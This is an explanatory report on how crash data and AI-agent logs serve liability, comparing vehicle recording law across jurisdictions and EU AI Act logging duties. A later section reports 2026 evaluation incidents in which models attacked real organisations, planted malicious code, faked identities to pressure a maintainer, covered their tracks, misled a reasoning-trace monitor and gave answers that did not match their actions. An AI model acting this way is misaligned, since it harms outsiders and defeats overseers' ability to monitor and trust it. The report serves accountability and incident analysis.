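Tesla's supporters filed briefs on 9 July 2026. The Chamber and three other trade groups object to making manufacturers liable for leaving out safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, argues in *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) that nothing Tesla did was bad enough to justify punishment. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory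 damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the limit is three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

These arguments mainly concern product design and the size of the award. Even if Tesla wins on them, the case will still show how a carmaker can fail to produce crash data stored on its own servers.

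### When evidence is lost or withheld

The Benavides case was in federal court, where Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic data and failures to disclose evidence. A party must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant data once it should anticipate a lawsuit.

| What the company did | What a federal court may do under Rule 37 |
|---|---|
| Never recorded the data | Nothing |
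| Deleted them routinely before it should have anticipated a lawsuit | Nothing |
| Carelessly lost them later, but another copy exists | Treat them as replaceable and rely on the other copy |
| Carelessly lost the only copy, which harmed the other side's case | Take measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm, such as allowing evidence about the loss |
| Lost them through a failure to take reasonable steps, intending to keep them from the other side | Tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable, or enter judgment against the company |
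| Kept them but disobeyed an order to produce them | Treat disputed facts as proved, exclude the company's evidence, enter judgment against it or hold it in contempt |

State courts have their own rules. California's Evidence Code, for example, lets a jury draw conclusions from a party's wilful suppression of evidence.

Tesla still had a copy of the data, so they were not lost in the sense of Rule 37. The court could instead penalize the company for failing to produce evidence, including by making it pay the other side's costs and telling the jury about the failure. Had the data been lost, the plaintiffs would have had to prove intent to obtain the harshest penalties, and intent is hard to prove when a large company says it searched badly. EU law presumes a defect when a defendant fails to disclose evidence, whether or not the failure was intentional.

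A court can use any of these powers to punish a company for losing or withholding a file only if someone finds out that the file existed. In the Florida case, this required a surviving chip, a deleted file that nothing had overwritten, and an expert who knew Tesla's software. A family with less money, or whose car had burned, might have accepted Tesla's answer.

The law should therefore not leave the only copy with the company that may have to pay. A privately owned car could keep the original crash record after uploading it, until the owner or an investigator has made a copy. If storage is short, the car could at least give the owner a receipt with the file's name, the time of the upload and a digital fingerprint (a short code computed from the file's contents). The receipt would not show what happened in the crash, but it would prove that the file had existed and reveal any later alteration.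 A robotaxi company owns both the car and the server, so someone independent of it would need to hold a copy.

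## One crash under four legal regimes

A driverless taxi comes up behind a broken-down lorry and stops. The only way round crosses a solid line into the oncoming lane, so the taxi sends a proposed path to a remote assistant, who approves it at 08:14:06. At 08:14:11 the taxi hits a cyclist coming the other way.

One company runs the taxi and employs the assistant. Another built the vehicle and its driving software. The taxi pulls away gently, at 1.2 metres per second squared, and hits the cyclist at about 22 km/h. Two seconds before impact, it was moving at 13 km/h and could have stopped in little more than a metre. If the cyclist was riding at 18 km/h, she and the taxi were still about 20 metres apart at that point. The assistant could have refused the path, and the software could have stopped the taxi after it set off. The companies will argue about which failure caused her injuries.

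We assume that the crash happens in 2028, the taxi is new, and Britain has adopted the retention period its law reformers proposed. The EU column covers only the cyclist's product claim against the manufacturer, because her other claims depend on national law.

| | Great Britain | Germany | EU product liability | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | The taxi's insurer | The taxi company as keeper, through its insurer | The manufacturer, if she proves a defect or the court presumes one | Nobody, until she settles or wins |
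| Who may recover from whom | The insurer from the manufacturer or anyone else liable | The insurer from the manufacturer | The manufacturer from others at fault, under national law | A defendant who pays, from others at fault |
| Deciding fact | Whether the taxi was driving itself | For her claim, that the taxi was in operation; for recovery, whether it was defective | Whether the taxi was defective | Whether the assistant was careless or the taxi defective |
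| Most relevant required record | Activation entry (proposed) | Time of the approval, and commands sent to the taxi | The taxi's request for help and the assistant's reply | Sensor data from the 30 seconds before impact |
| Who stores it | The authorised self-driving entity | The keeper | The vehicle | The law does not specify |
| How long | 39 months (proposed) | No fixed period | No minimum; new entries replace old ones | Three years after the collision |
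| Who can obtain it | The regulator; the insurer, if ministers adopt the proposed duty | The authorities, and anyone who needs it for a claim from the accident | The cyclist, by court order once she has sued | The DMV on demand; the cyclist once she has sued |
| What follows if it is missing | Prison for deliberately destroying safety information that the regulator required | No fine for failing to store it | A presumed defect, if the taxi lacks a required logger or the manufacturer withholds evidence | Possible loss of the permit; a jury may count deliberate suppression against the company |

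### Who pays for the assistant's mistake

In Britain, the insurer would rarely succeed in arguing that the assistant, and not the taxi, caused the crash. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, an accident that an automated vehicle partly caused counts as one that it caused. The Act also allows few policy exclusions that the insurer could use to avoid liability.

A better argument for the insurer is that the taxi was not driving itself. The definition of autonomous travel in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* excludes a vehicle that somebody is monitoring in order to intervene immediately. Merely approving a path probably isn't such monitoring. But if the assistant kept watching, ready to stop the taxi, and a court applied this definition to the 2018 Act, the insurer could argue that the cyclist had to prove somebody was careless. She would then lose her easiest claim because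 the assistant had been conscientious. A court would have good reason to resist that result, but operators should still record what their assistants do after an approval.

The German cyclist avoids this argument because the keeper is liable for injuries the taxi causes while in operation, whoever chose its path. The dispute over the assistant and the software begins when the keeper's insurer tries to recover what it paid.

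In her product claim under EU law, the assistant's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes her if a defect also contributed to the crash. If the software behaved as it should and only the assistant made a mistake, there may be no defect. However, the Product Liability Directive treats some digital services as components of a product when the product could not perform one of its functions without them. It is uncertain whether that includes a person in a control room, and a taxi that cannot pass a lorry without the assistant's help would be a good test case.

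In California the cyclist has to prove carelessness or a defect. She could sue the taxi company over the approval, because an employer is generally liable for its employee's carelessness, and she could sue the manufacturer over the software. Each company could blame the other. If one company had both built and run the taxi, she would have much less need to establish whether the approval or the software was at fault.

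The cyclist's own conduct can reduce her compensation under all four regimes. HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) notes that the British insurer pays less if the injured person contributed to the accident. German law reduces the keeper's liability in the same way, and the EU directive and Californian law also allow reductions. If she was riding without lights or had swerved, the record of her movements could change the award even if nobody disputes who must pay.

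### Half of the evidence in each place

To judge the assistant, a court needs to know when he approved the path and what he could see at that moment. None of the four regimes clearly requires a record of both.

The German recorder stores the time of the approval, and the assistant's intervention triggers a recording even if no collision follows. But it stores no images or detected objects, so the cyclist does not appear in it. The EU log doesn't show the cyclist either, but it includes the taxi's request as well as the reply. If the request came at 08:14:04, the assistant took two seconds to decide, which would be strong evidence that he did not look properly.

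The sensor data California requires begin 25 seconds before the approval. They may show her riding towards the lorry long before the taxi moved, but the recorder rule does not mention messages from a remote assistant. The images required by the new UN regulation would begin only two seconds before the approval, so they would miss much of what he should have considered. Even a complete set of camera images would not prove what appeared on his screen, because the connection may have dropped or delayed frames.

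Britain's proposed minimum list contains neither the approval nor the images. Ministers could easily add the approval, because the 2024 Act lets them require operators, as well as authorised self-driving entities, to collect and share information.

Germany also requires the supervisor to investigate a safe stop before ending it. If that duty applied here, a supervisor who approved the request two seconds after it was made probably would not have met it.

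The German ordinance also requires vehicles to send data directly to the competent authority in certain situations or after certain events. If these include collisions, as they should, an independent body would hold a copy that neither company could lose, which would have helped the plaintiffs in Benavides.

None of these records would show how the taxi chose its path, such as whether it predicted that the cyclist would give way. Investigators can learn that only from the companies' engineers and documents. British regulators have the strongest express powers to obtain this evidence. They can require a company to convert information into another form and to make anyone who has worked for it available for questioning, including an assistant based abroad. Prosecutors generally cannot use the assistant's answers against him, except in cases about false statements or suppressed information, so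 it is easier for him to admit that he approved the path without looking.

All four regimes depend on triggers or listed events, so a small change to the crash can change which recording duties apply. Suppose the cyclist swerves, falls and breaks her wrist without touching the taxi. The German recorder should still store the episode, and the EU log would still contain the request and the reply. California's recorder rule would not apply, because there was no collision.

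### Thirty months later

The differences in custody and retention matter most to someone who delays seeking legal advice. Suppose the cyclist hopes to recover fully, does not, and sees a lawyer 30 months after the crash.

In Britain she is still within the three-year limit for suing, and the proposed retention period has nine months left. In California the recording should still exist, but she has probably missed the two-year deadline to sue. In Germany she can still sue, but the keeper may have deleted the data at any time or may still have all of it. Under the EU directive she also has time to sue, but a busy taxi could have overwritten the relevant log entries within a few months.

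The EU presumptions also leave a gap when the log has been overwritten. The taxi had the logger the law requires, and the manufacturer cannot disclose entries that no longer exist. Neither fact supports a presumption of defect. She would have to show that proof was excessively difficult and that a defect was likely. Asking for the log in the first week would have been far easier, but the directive gives her no right to demand it from the taxi company, if that is who holds it.

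A missing record harms different people under different regimes. In Britain, losing the activation entry may barely affect the cyclist, because the taxi had no driver and the insurer would have to explain who else was driving. In Germany, a missing record most harms the keeper's insurer, which has already paid and needs evidence against the manufacturer. In California, the cyclist bears most of the disadvantage herself unless a court sanctions the company. The EU directive can shift that disadvantage to the manufacturer.

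No regime is best for her at every stage. German law gives her the clearest right to data before she sues, but the data contain nothing about her. California requires the most useful recording of the approach to the crash, but she must sue to see it. The EU has the best civil remedy for a missing logger but sets no minimum period for keeping the log. A sensible law would combine California's recording requirement with Germany's right of access, and would require the data to be kept at least until her time to sue had run out.

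### If a human had to take over

Now suppose a privately owned Level 3 car is travelling along a main road at 50 km/h. It issues a takeover request 12 seconds before it hits the cyclist, and the driver puts his hands on the wheel 1 second before impact. At constant speed, the car covers about 167 metres between the request and the impact, but only 14 metres in the last second. Firm braking would need about 16 metres to stop it, so the legal argument is mostly about the 11 seconds in which the driver did not respond.

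Hands on the wheel do not prove that he was driving. The 2024 Act defines control as control of the vehicle's motion, so a man who rests his hands there while the system steers is still a user-in-charge. If he did take control, his immunity from prosecution in Britain depends heavily on the length of the transition period:

- With a 15-second period, he took over in time and may keep his immunity.
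- With a 10-second period, time ran out two seconds before impact, and he loses it unless the car failed to cope with his lack of response.

The cyclist's payment does not depend on this distinction. The insurer owes her compensation if the car's automated driving even partly caused the accident.

In Germany the keeper's insurer pays her, and the law presumes that the driver was at fault. Eleven seconds is hard to reconcile with a duty to take over "without delay", though he could argue that the warning was inaudible or that the car should have braked in the meantime. The vehicle must store the takeover request and any change of control, but the statute does not list hands on the wheel among the data to be stored. The entries may also be hard to obtain. The German motoring club ADAC complained in *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen* (2019) that nobody had settled where vehicles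 should store them or how people entitled to them could get access. The Road Traffic Act still leaves it to an ordinance to specify the storage medium, its location and who must store the data.

The manufacturer would be liable under the EU directive if the request came too late or the car failed to respond properly while it waited. The UN recorder for lane keeping would have a time stamp for the request, whereas seven seconds of images would begin five seconds after it. But if the log records only whole seconds, two entries stamped one second apart could be separated by anything from a fraction of a second to nearly two seconds.

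The 30 seconds of sensor data that California requires would begin 18 seconds before the request. But if the driver switched the system off when he grabbed the wheel, the gap in the rule that the Pony.ai crash exposed could remove the duty to keep that data, even though the system had been driving for 29 of the 30 seconds.

### Does liability determine the record?

If liability rules determine what machines record, the records should change when the facts that people need to prove change. The best evidence that they do is German law, which requires a record of handovers at Level 3 and of the supervisor's approvals at Level 4.

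The retention rules suggest even more strongly that these duties were designed around liability claims, since safety engineers would have no obvious reason to choose them. Under Germany's Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz), the longer storage period at Level 3 applies only after an event covered by section 7(1), which makes the keeper liable. Claimants' access to the data also depends on section 7(1). Britain's proposed 39-month retention period likewise follows the time limit for injury claims.

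California's hard-braking reports and the UN's fleet monitoring do not fit the thesis, because both apply even if nobody has been hurt or has a claim. That makes sense for a regulator trying to prevent the next crash but has little to do with liability.

The American states are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, and they count against the thesis. Their recording duties differ widely, yet an injured cyclist can bring much the same claims in all of them. Arizona identifies a company for the police to cite but does not require a recorder for automated driving, so deciding who is responsible clearly did not lead its legislature to require the evidence.

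International rules raise a similar difficulty, because the UN's lane-keeping recorder stores the same events whether a country makes the insurer pay first, as Britain does, or the vehicle's keeper, as Germany does. This is weaker evidence than the American comparison, since both countries need to know whether a human was driving and so can use the same recorder. But it does show that countries can agree on what to record without agreeing on who pays.

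The omissions also count against the thesis. In the taxi crash, the cyclist's position and movements bear on whether the assistant was careless, how the software performed and whether the cyclist's compensation should be reduced for her own fault. A recorder designed mainly for claims would store this data, but the German Level 4 list and the EU log don't include it.

Safety rules can also influence liability law. EU vehicle regulators wrote the logging rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022. Two years later, the Product Liability Directive built on those rules by attaching a legal consequence to missing loggers.

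The thesis is therefore too strong. Liability explains a good deal about how long some records are kept, who may ask for them and why so many include the moment of handover. Safety oversight better explains fleet reports, braking data and much of the technical content. Making a party liable does not ensure that anyone will keep the record, so a legislature that wants injured people to have evidence must expressly require it.

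## What AI agents must log today, and how incidents have been reconstructed

The EU's general logging duty for AI systems covers only those the law classifies as high-risk and does not apply until December 2027. Until then, the evidence of what an AI agent did depends mostly on which logs several companies choose to keep. The best-documented agent incidents so far happened during tests of hacking ability in 2026, where researchers had unusually complete logs. Even so, Anthropic had to revise its first account of why its Claude models had acted as they did.

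### One order, several companies

Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI agent to order stock. A software firm built the agent around a language model that another company, the model developer, runs on its own computers. A typical run goes like this:

1. The shop's manager writes an instruction to order 40 lamps and to ask her before spending more than £500.
2. The software firm's program adds its own standing instructions and a list of tools, then sends everything to the model.
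3. The model generates a reasoning trace and then a tool call, which is a structured request to do something, such as check a price.
4. The program carries out the call and returns the result to the model. Steps 3 and 4 may repeat hundreds of times.
5. If an order would cost more than £500, the program pauses and asks the manager to approve it.
6. The program places the order on the supplier's website through the shop's account.

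| Log | Who usually holds it | What it can help settle |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and approvals | The shop and the software firm | What the shop authorised |
| Standing instructions, tools and permissions | The software firm | What the agent was able and allowed to do |
| Full reasoning trace and exact model version | The model developer | What the model generated before it acted |
| Tool calls and results | The software firm | What the agent did, and on what information |
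| The order as received | The supplier | What took effect outside |

Suppose 400 lamps arrive at £12 each, with a bill for £4,800 instead of £480. If the tool call specified 40, the mistake happened after the model made the call. If it specified 400 and the program never requested approval, the spending check failed too, and the software firm should be responsible for that failure. If the manager approved the order, the dispute would be about what her screen showed, as it would for the remote assistant who approved the taxi's path.

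The shop will probably suffer the loss, and it may have only the original instruction and an invoice. Model developers often give customers only a summary of the reasoning trace, and may delete their own copy within weeks.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long run the program periodically replaces earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out the £500 limit, a later purchase above it will look like disobedience in the full log, even though the limit was no longer in the model's input. A useful record therefore has to include both the summaries and the text they replaced.

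### What the AI Act requires

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, a high-risk AI system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, the provider's monitoring after sale, and the deployer's monitoring in use. ("Provider" is the Act's word for a company that supplies an AI system under its own name, which here would be the software firm.)

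The Act specifies minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, a company compliance guide, wrongly presents much the same list as the minimum for high-risk systems generally. For an agent that screens job applicants, the Act doesn't specify whether the log must include each tool call, the text of each result or the reasoning trace. EU vehicle law is much more specific about what a fully automated vehicle must log.

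All three purposes concern oversight rather than compensation. The retention period also fits oversight better than litigation. Article 19 of the EU AI Act, *Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers. A company that kept its logs only for the six-month minimum could delete them long before the Product Liability Directive's three-year limit for claims expires.

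Each company must keep only the logs it controls. If the model developer is neither the provider nor the deployer of the finished agent, these articles don't require it to keep the reasoning trace. Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The provider could use that contract to obtain the trace, but the Act doesn't require it to do so.

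A regulator can demand a provider's logs if it gives reasons. The Act gives an injured person no equivalent right, although some people affected by high-risk decisions have a right to an explanation.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must normally tell the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and two days for the disruption of infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, then the authorities.

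After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This could be the Act's most useful preservation rule for AI agents, because investigators can rerun an incident only if the same version of the model still exists. But the rule would apply to a share order that caused ruinous losses only if lost money counts as serious harm to property, which seems doubtful.

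### Which agents are high-risk, and when

The classification depends mainly on what the provider intends the system to do, and much less on how independently the system acts. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, and National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples.

| Agent | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | Yes |
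| Assesses whether a consumer can have a loan | Yes |
| Puts incoming job applications into folders by date | Probably not, because the task is narrow and procedural |
| Orders stock, books travel or trades shares | Not for that reason alone |
| Writes software and runs it | Not for that reason alone |

An agent that profiles individuals for one of the listed uses stays high-risk, however narrow its task. The shop's general office agent would also become high-risk if the shop used it to rank applicants. Under Article 25, the shop would then take on the provider's duties, though it probably could not change what the agent logs.

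A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed that category. Its recitals exclude AI used only for user assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience. An agent that reschedules a factory's machines to save electricity would therefore be excluded, but one intended to stop a machine before it injures someone could still be high-risk. The law firm Paul Weiss reports that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification.

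The same regulation postponed the duties. Under the amended EU AI Act's *Article 113*, they apply to the sensitive uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2028. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little effect until the rules for classifying systems as high-risk apply.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025. Article 12 leaves much open, and a standard could specify which events to log and in what format. Following the standard would be voluntary, and would create a legal presumption of compliance only once European standards bodies had adopted it and the Commission had published a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*.

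The Act therefore doesn't cover most agents that handle a company's money, files and software. Their makers may still log a lot, because they need logs to fix faults and bill customers, but they can choose what to keep.

### Who answers for an agent's acts

An AI agent has no legal personality, so it can't owe anyone damages. Courts have to find a responsible person or company, and so far they have tended to reject attempts to blame the software.

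In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. A tribunal in British Columbia called this argument "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

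The chatbot only answered questions and the tribunal hears small claims, so the decision doesn't bind other courts on agents that spend money. The case is still instructive on evidence, because Moffatt had a screenshot of what the chatbot told him and would otherwise have needed the airline's own log to prove it.

California enacted a similar principle in AB 316, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still contest causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else. In the lamp example, the software firm could not argue that the agent acted by itself, but it could argue that the manager approved 400 lamps. The statute makes the logs more important but doesn't require anyone to keep them. American states showed the same pattern with vehicles.

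Some claims also depend on what somebody knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a trading program that had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether the seller knew of the other side's mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. This approach works for software that follows fixed rules, but much less well for a language model, because no programmer chose the particular action in advance.

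The Law Commission of England and Wales raises this problem in its 2025 discussion paper, *AI and the Law*. It warns of "liability gaps", in which AI causes harm and nobody is legally responsible, and identifies autonomy and opacity as causes. It also mentions, but does not recommend, the radical option of giving some AI systems legal personality. That would do little for the shop unless the agent also had money or insurance, and the shop would still need the logs to prove its claim.

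### Incidents that came to light through stored transcripts

AI companies and governments test whether models can break into simulated computer networks. They often switch off the safeguards that apply to ordinary users to measure a model's full ability. In 2026, several of these tests affected real organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic's longer assessment in September added a fourth incident. In all four cases, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

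Investigators reconstructed the conduct in detail from the transcripts. In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 numbered actions. It decided early on to publish a harmful software package in a public repository and spent most of the run trying to do so. Fifteen outside systems eventually installed the package. Throughout the run, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning trace that the internet was simulated.

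The same transcripts also contained evidence about the humans' role. None of the instructions stated which systems the model was allowed to attack, and an outside partner had built all the misconfigured tests. If a victim sued, the instructions and settings would help divide responsibility between Anthropic and that partner, regardless of what the model's trace contained.

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth incident was found in August, while staff were assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. An automated filter selected 9.2 million of them, and a Claude model reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

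The fourth incident happened in January 2026. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, the AI Act's usual minimum retention period for high-risk systems, it could not have found that incident in August. The harm had gone unreported, so nobody had asked the company to preserve the evidence.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI ran one type of challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

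In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute's staff discovered it on 28 July, after general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. The staff had transcripts of everything, but nobody was watching the transcripts while the tests ran.

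After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which could have misled an investigator who saw only the public page afterwards. Another agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so an account name did not reliably show which run had used it.

### What replaying the scenario added

Anthropic's July post described the incidents as closer to operational failures, based on reasoning traces in which the models called the targets part of a simulation. By September the company had concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards that view, and that the post should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed.

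Replay was a major reason the assessment changed. Investigators stop a stored transcript just before an important action, change the information the model sees, and let it continue. Another AI system simulates the outside world's responses, so the replay does no harm. If the model then acts differently, that is evidence that the changed information mattered. Uber did something similar when it ran revised software on data from the Tempe crash.

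Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system at all. It showed fresh copies of the model each result from the original run in isolation, and they judged 79 per cent to be signs of a real system. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but its reasoning trace from the original run clearly showed it doing so for only about 1 per cent of the results.

In UK AISI's experiments, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the compaction summary from which Mythos 5 resumed its work. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

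| Change to the record | Result with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic added signs that the internet was real | The trace acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from 11; harmful or out-of-bounds actions stayed at about 45 per cent |
| Anthropic added a line stating outright that the system was real | The model never continued by its original route, though it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays |
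| Anthropic added a reminder of the task's limits as the latest message | The model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays |
| Anthropic placed the same reminder three turns earlier | The model stopped in 40 per cent |
| Järviniemi and colleagues added all 16 pieces of information | The model continued the attack in every replay |
| Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section forbidding the attack | The model continued in 3 of 25 replays |

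These results weaken the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked information. With about four of the additions, it attacked even though it usually answered, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in this comparison often showed the same mismatch between their answers and their actions.

One blunt line stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays, but 16 additions did not in UK AISI's (second and fifth rows). The replays concern different incidents, and the position of the information may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest result, whereas UK AISI put its additions in a long summary of earlier work. The reminder about the task's limits also lost much of its effect within three turns. A court judging whether an operator gave a clear warning would therefore want to know when the warning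 appeared as well as what it said.

Replay can also correct a favourable impression of a model. An unreleased Anthropic model stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real. When investigators reran the transcript from points near where it stopped, the model continued the attack in most cases, so the good outcome may have been luck. Investigators need repeated runs to tell whether the behaviour in a single transcript was typical.

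Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The rate was 8 per cent or less for the other six models, and zero for two of them. AB 316 lets a defendant argue that the harm was unforeseeable, but a developer that knew of a 60 per cent rate before releasing a model would struggle to make that argument.

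### What stayed uncertain

The investigators know far more about what the models did than about why. Both teams concluded that Mythos 5 tended to favour interpretations that let it finish the task, which UK AISI calls "motivated reasoning". The evidence for this is good, because all the clearly invalid justifications that UK AISI identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. UK AISI suspects the cause is training that rewards completing tasks, but lacks the training data to test this. Anthropic looked for a single root cause in its own training and did not find one.

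The answers also depended on the questions. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of cases when Anthropic asked normally, and in 27 per cent when Anthropic promised that the operators would not read the reply. In UK AISI's tests, three models gave answers that clearly did not match their conduct when asked only whether the maintainer was real. More models did so when asked about harm.

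A replay never exactly reproduces the original event. The simulated responses may be unrealistic, and a model that resumes halfway through an attack may simply continue what is already in its context. Some models also detect that the replay is artificial. In 89 per cent of runs of the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's trace contained a statement that its tool results were fabricated, and UK AISI left the model out of the replay findings for a similar reason. Several newer Claude models attacked much less often but more often suspected that their conduct was being tested, so their low attack rates may overstate how well they would behave in real use.

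Small samples also make the rates uncertain. Three attacks in 25 replays is 12 per cent, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

The uncertainty about motive would matter little for many civil claims. If the maintainer had suffered a loss, he could use the transcript to prove what the agent did and UK AISI's settings to prove that it had internet access. Replay would be more useful for testing whether a clearer instruction would have prevented the attack, which affects how a court divides the blame.

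A private claimant would struggle to commission this kind of investigation, because it requires the stored transcript, the full reasoning trace, the same version of the model and permission to run it without its usual safeguards. UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and published the Mythos 5 transcript from its own incident. These arrangements were voluntary, but they are a good example for a court that has to protect confidential information without leaving the developer as the only judge of its own product.

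### Proposals for better agent records

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes three measures: identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. UK AISI took three days to notice its incident, and real-time monitoring might have shortened that delay. But monitors that rely on reasoning traces can be misled. When Anthropic tested one on the Mythos 5 incident afterwards, the model's claims that everything was simulated led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. The company's monitors that block actions as they happen did catch the behaviour.

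*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests giving each instance of a system, such as a single conversation, an identifier that could link to information about the system, including past incidents. If every order from the shop's agent carried an identifier for the run, the supplier could tell it apart from an order that an employee placed with the same password. The supplier would know whom to ask for the shop's instructions without needing to know the instructions themselves. An agent willing to create false identities might not present its real one, so the software that connects it to the outside world would have to attach the identifier, and the model would have to be unable to change or remove it.

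Governments have mostly offered guidance. Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) asks organisations to limit in advance what an agent can do, keep named people accountable and monitor the agent in use. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for views in a February 2026 concept paper on how to identify agents, authorise them and log their actions. Neither document gives an injured person a right to see any records.

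A hash chain is a well-tested way to guard against somebody altering a log. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. A company that controls the whole log could still rewrite it from that point and recalculate the fingerprints. To prevent this, it has to regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with someone independent, who learns nothing about the log's contents.

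Securing a log this way takes little computing power. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), arranged the fingerprints in a tree and recorded 1,750 events a second on a single processor core. A proof that one event belonged to a log of 80 million took 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a simple chain. If each of Mythos 5's 1,881 actions produced five entries, securing them at that speed would take a little over five seconds on 17-year-old hardware.

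The contents cost more to store and protect. An office agent's log may include customers' emails, medical details and passwords. Keeping the text separate from its fingerprint can reduce the conflict with privacy law, because a company can then delete a customer's message and still prove that it has not altered the rest of the log. But deleting the message may remove the only evidence of why the agent acted.

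Tamper-evident logging also protects only what enters the log. If the software firm never recorded the approval screen, an unbroken chain of fingerprints would not show whether the manager saw 40 lamps or 400.

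## Which vehicle recording duties would work for AI agents

Vehicle recording duties depend on conditions that are mostly met on roads. A collision is sudden, a sensor can detect it, and the people involved usually notice. The vehicle has a number plate and normally an insurer. An agent's mistake, by contrast, may go unnoticed for months, and several companies may each hold part of the record. No general law requires anyone to license or insure an agent, and its log may contain private messages from people uninvolved in the dispute.

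Agents are easier to investigate than cars in two respects. First, most of what they receive and do is text, which is cheap to store. If a run has 200 steps and each adds 5 kilobytes, the run takes 1 megabyte. A business with 1,000 runs a day would then record about 1.1 terabytes in three years, which fits on one ordinary disk. Second, investigators can sometimes replay a run.

### An order for 500 chairs

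A hotel manager tells a purchasing service to buy 50 chairs at €40 each. The service is the deployer, and a separate developer built the agent it uses. The agent orders 500 chairs, so the hotel pays €20,000 instead of €2,000.

A minimum log for this run needs eight entries:

1. the manager's instruction, in her own words, with her identity and the time;
2. the deployer's standing instructions and spending limits, and the agent's version;
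3. the seller's offer, as the agent received it;
4. the command that the agent issued;
5. the basket just before payment;
6. the approval check, including whether it ran, what the manager saw and how she replied;
7. the seller's confirmation;
8. the payment receipt.

The table compares four ways the order could have gone wrong. In each, the first suspect is whoever controlled the step where 50 became 500.

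| Entry | Manager's mistake | Deployer's mistake | Developer's mistake | Misleading seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Buy 500 | Buy 50 | Buy 50 | Buy 50 |
| Standing instructions | No rule on quantity | "Round up to the bulk quantity" | No rule on quantity | No rule on quantity |
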